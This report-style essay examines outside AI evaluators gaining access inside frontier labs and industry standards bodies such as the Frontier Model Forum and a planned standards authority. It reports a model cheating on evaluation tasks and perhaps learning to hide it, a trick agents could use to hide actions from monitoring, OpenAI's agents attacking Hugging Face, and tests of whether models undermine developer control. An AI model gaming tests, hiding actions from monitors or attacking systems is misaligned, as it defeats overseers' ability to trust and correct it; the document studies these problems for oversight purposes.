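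The test also showed how little an outsider can sometimes learn from a model alone. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. Sol cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol cheated openly, since OpenAI had noticed the misbehaviour and reported it. If a later model appeared to cheat less, it might have improved or might have learned to hide its cheating. METR thought ordinary testing before release couldn't show which, because the evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

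### How often companies respond

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies fix the faults outside evaluators find. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation groups had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models, including 211 unfavourable test results about an identifiable model or developer that might amount to a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

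They found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a changed model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and said it was responding to the finding.

That test is demanding because it treats a problem that a company fixed quietly the same as one it ignored, and security teams have good reasons not to publicize every vulnerability they fix. The 86% is therefore the share of findings with no adequate visible response. The share that companies actually neglected must be lower, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

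Governments did no better. Casper and his co-authors found some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but binding action in only one case. They want formal rules on access, responses and verification, like those for food, drugs and finance. Casper had publicly called for stronger outside evaluation two months earlier, so he was not neutral, but the study's criteria are clear enough for others to repeat the count.

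The study weakens the case that evaluators could replace a safety-minded lab as a source of influence. Evaluators can find problems without a frontier model of their own, but labs have rarely responded visibly to their findings.

### How evaluators got inside

METR was moving towards deeper access well before Amodei's pledge. In November 2025, METR (2025) announced a plan to assess the risk from each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time. It started a pilot the following February with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains. In March, a METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses.

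OpenAI allowed something similar that summer. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher into the company from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and the laptops the company lent them never left the building. The researchers found, among other things, a trick agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

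METR has a better claim than Anthropic to have started the practice. Amodei added a public promise of much broader access, in an essay that also urged the industry to slow down. Within the week, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft joined Altman in endorsing embedded evaluators.

The evaluators quickly tried to pin down what the promise meant. On 18 September more than 100 people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It set five conditions:

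1. Evaluators must be independent. A lab can't own them, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on what they find.
2. Each lab should bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators must be able to publish their findings and speak directly to the lab's board. The lab may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect things such as trade secrets, privacy and security.
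4. The lab must not retaliate, through lawsuits or funding, for an unflattering result.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the lab's own senior risk staff, including private conversations with employees.

Several signatories work for organisations that stood to gain from such access, including METR, SecureBio and Transluce. But the conditions would also make their work more useful to everyone else. A week later, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, raised a more basic difficulty. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that the science did not yet support talk of "auditing". There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so an evaluator's conclusions rest partly on judgement, and other researchers need to see the evidence behind them.

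On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. They pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, a much looser commitment than giving them employee-like access. The accord's deadlines did not come until 3 December, after Anthropic and OpenAI had announced their programmes.

The labs were less generous with evaluators in private than in public. In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, fearing leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October METR published its own proposal, asking for private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*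 quotes a person familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic had recently become more open in them.

### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encouraged staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues and compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing inspectors permanently in big banks.

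METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic is building three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do a narrow review and need permission to publish it. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names Accenture as an evaluator and mentions early talks with Hugging Face, the target of July's attack.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own task:

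- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second METR review of its monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
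- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

Apollo's agreement is the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic because both involve a team of six and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) publicly describes the Apollo agreement's terms.

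| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| What the lab can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information it can't share for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
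| Publication | No veto on findings | Two reports with independent conclusions |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions |
| Right to object | Can question redactions publicly | Can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| Duration | Part of a new system of three tiers | Four months |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold or redact information just because it is unflattering, according to Apollo and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

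Critics say this is not what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed really able to talk to employees. None of the groups could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee without approval approaches Apollo's team, OpenAI has to be told before they have a substantive conversation, which could easily discourage someone with bad news. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms fell short of the pledge. He thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company.

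OpenAI answers that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. This is a reasonable defence of starting small, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more. OpenAI's announcement mentioned the White House accord but not his pledge.

OpenAI's terms clearly fail the open letter's condition on access, and probably the one on publication. Anthropic's terms for METR come much closer to meeting the conditions, but its lower-tier evaluators need approval to publish, which would not meet them. Both companies still choose who inspects them. Transluce's chief executive signed the letter in September, and by November Transluce had accepted a pilot at OpenAI. Evaluators who cannot compel access may decide that restricted access is better than none.

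### METR's November assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November METR published its most detailed look inside a frontier lab, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much faster Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the change was due to AI. The work began on 12 August, a month before Amodei's pledge, and Anthropic treats it as separate from the new programme. The assessment is still the best available evidence of what evaluators can achieve with deep access.

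Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the project. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration,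 and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

Access to unreleased models and internal data made this estimate possible and provided a check on the staff's beliefs. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, employees who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. The models were improving only about twice as fast.

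METR also contradicted Anthropic in public. After reading both the public and private versions of the company's August risk report, it judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This mattered because the policy's promises on delay and outside review can be triggered if automation doubles the pace of AI progress.

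A similar disagreement had occurred in May, when METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the section's conclusion. Anthropic let METR publish that finding too, then gave it more access.

Readers can't check the November findings. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had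 received a job offer from Anthropic during the work and turned it down.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing exactly what drove the speedup would be commercially damaging and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

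McCandlish has a point, since a recipe for faster AI research would add to the risk METR was investigating. But that point also complicates the idea that a safety-minded lab should stay at the frontier. A leading lab has important evidence to show evaluators, but the further ahead it is, the more that evidence would help rivals, and the less of it the lab or the evaluators can safely publish.

The October agreement with METR should help because it allows redactions only in narrow categories. But Anthropic's announcement gives "compute or training information" as an example of what it can't share publicly, so much of the same evidence might remain secret.

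It is hard to say how much the assessment harmed Anthropic. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and a finding that its models were improving twice as fast would not have put off every investor. METR's comment on the August report was more embarrassing. METR's findings may also have contributed to the training pause that Anthropic announced later in November, though Amodei called it a precaution.

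### What else was pushing the labs

The summer's security incidents are the strongest common cause. Other admissions of misbehaving models followed the Hugging Face attack, and Cotra notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Both companies therefore needed to reassure people, and bringing in an independent inspector is an obvious way to do that. Staff resignations probably added to the pressure, because a lab worried about losing safety researchers has another reason to let in respected outsiders.

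The White House's role is easier to date. Amodei and Altman made their promises 17 days before the accord, so the accord can't explain them, although the companies may have known that something was coming. The accord better explains OpenAI's actual agreements. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord. Limited pilots are enough to meet a promise of independent assessment, but not one of employee-like access.

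California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack also came on 16 November. Transluce had announced its pilot on 13 November, so the suit itself almost certainly didn't prompt that agreement. But the state had been investigating OpenAI since September, and a company expecting a lawsuit has good reason to show that it welcomes scrutiny.

Embedded evaluators were also the least demanding part of Amodei's proposal. CNA reports that AI companies were promoting them as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing down. A rival could accept evaluators without delaying a model, and the White House could support them while President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown. This probably helped the practice spread, and it is a reason not to read too much into the endorsements.

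### Whether a trailing lab's pledge would have worked

Anthropic was near the frontier in September 2026 but probably not in the lead, since OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra topped Epoch AI's index that month. If Altman was following Amodei, the leading lab was again following one close behind it.

Anthropic's position near the frontier can't have been enough by itself. It was also near the frontier in 2024, when it promised outside reviews of its compliance, and OpenAI did not copy that promise. Two years later, a more intrusive promise drew a reply within a day. The biggest difference was that the incidents had made outside scrutiny much harder to refuse.

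G42's promise of external reviews attracted no fewer followers than Anthropic's, so it can't settle whether a lab further back could have had the same effect. In September 2026 a pledge from Mistral or Cohere would have embarrassed OpenAI less. Altman could have replied that a company without very dangerous models has little for an inspector to find, but he couldn't say that about Anthropic, which had dangerous models of its own and competes with OpenAI for the same customers and staff.

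The Paris call of November 2026 loosely fits this picture. Mistral and Cohere signed it, but Google and Meta, which had both signed the White House accord, did not. Support from two trailing companies evidently did not bring in two of the largest. But Google and Meta may have had other objections, and a request from the American president carries more weight than any lab's example.

The other large developers have made less visible progress than Anthropic and OpenAI. Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot early in the year, and xAI has given METR access to its models in the past. All three have pledged under the accord to use outside auditors or evaluators. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea, but the company was not among the accord's six signatories. It is unclear whether any of the four has since given an outsider access similar to an employee's.

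OpenAI would probably have admitted evaluators in some form without Amodei's pledge. It had already let METR and Redwood in for three weeks, it had to answer for an attack, and it later signed the accord. The pledge from a close rival most likely led Altman to make a stronger promise than he otherwise would have. By the end of November, OpenAI had kept only part of that promise.

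## Industry standards bodies: the Frontier Model Forum and the planned standards authority

Evaluators who want to work inside a lab have had to negotiate with each company separately, and Apollo Research got much narrower access from OpenAI than METR got from Anthropic. A standards body is an organisation that writes common rules for an industry and may test or audit compliance. It could set common access terms for every lab without needing a model of its own. If standards bodies spread safety practices well, a careful lab has less reason to stay at the frontier, unless the body admits only frontier labs.

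### Who can join the Frontier Model Forum

The industry already has one standards body, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in July 2023. In their joint announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised to work on tests for frontier models and a public library of solutions. Five days earlier, these four and three other companies had promised the White House that they would set up or join a forum for sharing safety standards, so creating the Forum partly fulfilled that promise. Amazon and Meta, which had made the same promise, joined in May 2024. The Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that it still had these six members.

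According to *Our mission*, the Frontier Model Forum identifies good practices, supports safety research and helps companies, governments and academics share information. It concentrates on risks from weapons of mass destruction and hacking, and it doesn't lobby. Its members have representatives on the board and pay for its work through fees, though the Forum doesn't give a figure. In October 2023, the founders and several donors also put more than $10 million into a separate fund for outside safety research.

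Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets out the entry rules as they stood in September 2024. A company had to:

- show that it could develop frontier models or deploy them at scale;
- acknowledge the risks publicly and publish guidelines for testing for them and reducing them;
- show that its safety reviews could delay or suspend a release;
- support safety research, including outside evaluations;
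- take part in the Forum's work and help to pay for it for at least three years.

The first rule ties influence to capability fairly loosely. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company can trail the leader by almost a year and still qualify. Alibaba and xAI were both within a year of the leader in mid-2026 and would probably have met the standard, but neither was a member. A cloud company might also qualify by selling another lab's model. METR, which had the idea for safety frameworks, could not join.

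The Forum's safety rules for members also seem to have been loose. Meta and Amazon joined almost nine months before they published safety frameworks, so the Forum must have accepted something less than a framework as published guidelines. Both companies wrote their frameworks just before the Seoul deadline, which suggests that membership alone had not led them to do so.

### What the Forum started and what it only recorded

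Information-sharing between rivals is the practice that most clearly began with the Forum. In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement to allow this, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement lets them tell each other about flaws in models, such as new jailbreaks, and about attempts to steal or tamper with models. They can also share evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping with a biological weapon or acting autonomously.

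Competitors that share such information might give away trade secrets or break laws against collusion, so the Forum spent about a year working with the companies' experts and lawyers on what they could share and how. It had already tried this kind of sharing on a small scale by helping to notify researchers at other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published threat reports.

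About a year after the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" questions, which both a defender and an attacker might ask. It planned to try sharing with frontier companies outside the Forum, but until then the arrangement did not include non-members such as xAI, which had weaker filters than its main rivals.

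Outsiders can't tell how much any of this improved the models. Sharing is voluntary, and a commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full agreement isn't public, so readers can't see how, or whether, the Forum would enforce it. The commenter still thought a private channel could help, because a company's lawyers may let staff show rivals safety research that the lawyers would never approve for publication. That seems right, but obstacles remained in May 2026, when the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) still called for clearer frameworks and legal protections to encourage companies to share.

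For the other practices it is associated with, the Forum mostly wrote down what labs were already doing, which is useful to a company starting from nothing. Its brief on thresholds for safety frameworks is dated 7 February 2025, more than a year after Anthropic and OpenAI had published their own thresholds. The brief came out four days after Meta's framework and two days before Amazon's, too late to have shaped either very much, although both companies may have seen drafts. The Forum followed it with technical reports on testing, thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment, all areas where labs had acted first.

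### Hassabis's proposal for a stronger body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would test models itself. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, took as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency. He wanted industry to provide most of the money, and a board that included independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. It would work like this:

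1. The body would choose a set of benchmarks and a pass mark. Any model above the mark would count as "Frontier-class", whatever country it came from and whether or not its weights were public.
2. The developer would voluntarily hand over the model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body, federal agencies and the government's national laboratories would test the model for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking. They could also look for deception and attempts to get round safeguards.
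4. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them would become a condition of selling the model in the United States.
5. After a release, the developer would work with the body to fix any critical weaknesses.

The body would update the tests perhaps every three months and drop any that had become too easy. The labs would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own secret tests, so that labs couldn't train their models to pass them. Hassabis added that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if things became serious enough.

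Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) notes that Hassabis wasn't the first to suggest FINRA as a model, but predicts that his support will give the idea much more weight. Something similar happened in 2023, when Anthropic made METR's idea famous. Google, like Anthropic then, was near the frontier but not in the lead.

Hassabis told Axios that the other lab leaders agreed "at a high level" and that he wanted the body running before the end of the year (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)). They did not agree on the details. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wanted a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a release. Hassabis's version would begin with volunteers.

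### How the plan lost its government supervisor

The government was interested at first. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) cites a Bloomberg report that within three days the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. A few days later, *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) described support for the idea as growing.

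Then the plan stalled. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House had drafted an executive order, but it now told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the draft order didn't have enough support inside the administration, and both accounts could easily be true.

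Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before Amodei called for coordination in his 12 September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, so the essay can't have started the talks. Twelve days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies meant to set up the body without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

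As 李 describes the plan, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how labs should carry out the promises they have already made, and set qualifications for auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complicated models, and nobody had settled how the two would divide the work.

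The candidates for chief executive, chair or scientific adviser reportedly included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and two former White House advisers, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who had worked with METR on the idea of safety frameworks, neither of whom ran a frontier lab. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

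### Whether SAFA has launched

SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. The clearest first-hand statement is from OpenAI, which confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). Hassabis had also linked his July proposal to Amodei's essay in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Both statements concern a plan, and the body's name, the candidates and the launch date (the end of 2026 or early 2027) come from people who spoke anonymously to The Information.

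The delay already matters because other deadlines come first. On 3 December the White House met the six companies that had signed its voluntary accord in September and set dates to implement it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will probably choose their auditors before SAFA can say who is qualified, and write their own minimum standards before it can suggest common ones. A body that opens in 2027 may find it easier to approve those arrangements than to replace them.

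### Who would be covered

李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. SAFA might cover them later if their models reached a threshold that SAFA would set. The membership rules were still undecided.

Some people in the industry worry that SAFA will become a barrier to entry. Three incumbents would decide which models need a review and what a developer must do to pass. A large company can handle tests, paperwork and a month's delay more easily than a small one. Open-source developers may be most at risk, because they could not follow a rule that assumed the developer could switch on a filter after release.

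Hassabis's design addresses part of this worry by exempting start-ups and academics whose models are below the threshold and by putting open-source representatives on the board. But a newcomer loses the exemption just when it becomes a serious competitor, and it is unclear whether SAFA will keep the open-source seats.

Leaving companies out causes the opposite problem. The lead changes so often that a 30-day review would take up more than half of a typical stay at the top. Nobody loses much if every lab has to wait, but if Meta doesn't have to, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would each give Meta a month's head start and would soon have a reason to shorten or abandon the review. ETV Bharat reports that Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products.

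The threshold also affects the case for staying at the frontier. Hassabis writes that being a Frontier Lab would carry "significant prestige". If only Frontier Labs get a voice in the rules, a safety-minded lab has to keep its models above the threshold to have a say. The rule itself would then make it partly true that a lab must stay at the frontier to spread safety practices, and it would also reward other labs for catching up. A standards body could avoid this by giving seats to evaluators and academics.

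### Three older industry bodies

Other industries have tried policing themselves, and their results differ a great deal.

FINRA has the most formal power. Constellation Research describes it as a private, member-funded non-profit that writes and enforces rules for Wall Street, licenses the people who work there, and watches for manipulation and insider trading. American law effectively requires brokers who deal with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. FINRA can demand records, fine a firm, or bar someone from the business, and a barred broker can't get around the ban by moving to a non-member firm.

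Even so, misconduct is fairly common. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) examines the disciplinary records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. Nobody knows what the figures would have been without FINRA, but they show that legal powers and full membership don't guarantee good behaviour. Researchers could count the offences because brokers have to disclose them, whereas AI labs have no comparable public record.

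The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a more encouraging precedent for a body without a frontier model, since it runs no reactors. American power companies founded it in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, and every American company that operates a nuclear plant belongs. Teams of INPO staff and engineers borrowed from other companies visit each plant about every two years. They watch crews at work, interview staff and give the plant a confidential grade. INPO shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, so each knows which companies are doing badly.

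The companies also have money at stake. They insure their plants through an insurer they jointly own, which expects its customers to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. Federal law makes every operator help pay the damages after a serious accident at any plant. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because one careless company could ruin the business for all.

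INPO's peer pressure sometimes needed the threat of a government shutdown to be effective. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but too little changed. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning assessment, and the company's top executives left.

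American reactors did become more reliable. In 1980 a typical one shut down automatically several times a year, and by the late 1990s it did so less than once a year. But the Commission had tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators had learned from experience, so the improvement wasn't all due to INPO. INPO's inspectors and the government's also missed corrosion that had eaten almost through the lid of a reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio by 2002.

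Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, is a cautionary example of an industry setting its own standards. The industry's trade association launched it in the United States in 1988, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes on pollution, safety and dealing with the public. In its first decade the association didn't require outside audits, and in practice it didn't expel members who fell short.

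King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. They used the toxic releases that more than 3,000 American chemical plants had reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. They compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business, then added up the results by company to compare members of the program with non-members over time.

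Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members and, if anything, more slowly. The whole industry was getting cleaner in those years, so someone reporting only on members could have called the programme a success.

The study can't fully rule out that members differed from non-members in some way the data missed. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, followed plants up to 2001 and found a similar result. Members' plants raised their toxic pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. In a separate study, the same researchers found that membership reduced accidents by more than two-thirds. An explosion is expensive for the company and hard to hide, whereas routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Self-regulation seems to work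 better when a failure is visible and hurts the firm responsible. The trade association later began to require outside certification.

| | Who belongs | What it can see | What happens to a firm that fails | Government behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Brokers dealing with the public, by law | Records and staff | Fines, suspension, a ban | Securities and Exchange Commission |
| INPO | Every American nuclear operator | Plants, crews and records | A bad grade among peers, higher premiums | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
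| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Members of a trade association | Mostly what firms reported | Very little | None supervising it |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six companies | What members choose to share | No published penalty | None supervising it |
| SAFA, as planned | Undecided; Meta probably outside at first | Undecided | Undecided | None |

SAFA currently looks more like Responsible Care than like the regulator it is modeled on. Stan notes that nobody has specified SAFA's enforcement powers. It also has no federal supervisor. Its founders had wanted one, so the lack of one isn't evidence of bad faith, but the chemical companies behind Responsible Care may have been sincere too.

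### Official standards are slower

Governments and international committees also write AI standards, with no frontier models and no need for a lab's permission. Their main handicap is speed.

In the United States this is the job of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. A law that took effect in January 2021 directed NIST to develop a framework on AI risks, and the agency published the final version two years later, shortly after ChatGPT was released. In July 2024 it added a supplement on generative AI, which lists help with chemical and biological weapons among a dozen risks. That month it also published draft guidance on preventing misuse of the most capable models, which it revised in a second draft in January 2025. All of these documents are voluntary. The misuse guidance is the closest to a frontier safety framework, but Anthropic, OpenAI and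 Google DeepMind had already published theirs when the first draft came out.

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The standard sets out how a company should manage AI, by assigning responsibilities, assessing the effects of its systems, keeping records and correcting mistakes. An outside auditor can certify that the company does so. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and large cloud companies have them too, partly because business customers ask for them. But the standard applies to any organisation that uses AI, including a bank with a chatbot. It has no thresholds for dangerous abilities, so a company can earn the certificate without testing whether its model could help someone make a weapon.

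In May 2023 the European Commission asked the official standards committees to write standards to support the AI Act, but they missed the April 2025 target. The request covered what the Act calls high-risk systems, such as recruitment software and medical devices, but not general-purpose models. For those, the EU therefore relies on its Code of Practice, which took about a year to write.

These bodies are slow partly because they seek agreement from many companies and countries, but that agreement also makes their standards harder to dismiss as one company's opinion. A small group of labs can write rules faster. The Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) quotes David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, saying that the time between generations of models is now "measured in weeks". A standard that takes two years to write will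 cover models that people no longer use. But Robinson worried about letting companies police themselves, which he called "no substitute for hard law".

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its safety framework how it takes account of national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A document from NIST, the Forum or SAFA could therefore affect a framework that the state can hold the company to. The developer doesn't have to adopt every standard, but it would have to publish some account of its approach, and a false account could bring a fine.

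### What a standards body needs instead of a frontier model

INPO can judge a control room without owning a reactor because operators let its teams in and lend it their engineers. An AI body would need similar access to unreleased models, internal test results and staff. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can use such access well. Hassabis's plan for secret tests would also need a lot of computing power and people who could earn far more at a lab. If only the labs can pay for that, they should pay a fixed levy, so that no company can cut its contribution after a bad result.

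SAFA also has to be able to penalize labs that fail. Without a government behind it, it could publish a lab's results or withdraw its approval, but these steps would matter only if customers, investors or insurers cared. The nuclear industry's insurance is harder to copy than it looks. Reactor owners share the cost of each other's accidents, but Google and Anthropic did not have to pay anything when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack hurt them only through the general loss of trust, and they might even have gained some of OpenAI's customers.

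Stronger powers could put the members at legal risk, because competitors who agree among themselves to delay products may be breaking competition law. The coordinated slowdown in Hassabis's proposal carries this risk, though a government supervisor would make the slowdown much easier to defend. The Forum avoids the problem by limiting its agreement to information about risks.

Near-complete membership is the hardest condition to meet without a law. Much of the chemical industry was outside Responsible Care, and a firm could leave if the rules became inconvenient. INPO doesn't have this problem, because a company can hardly run a reactor in the United States without joining. SAFA's founders are three of the strongest AI developers, so they have more influence than most volunteers would, but Meta is sceptical and Chinese open-weight developers have little reason to join.

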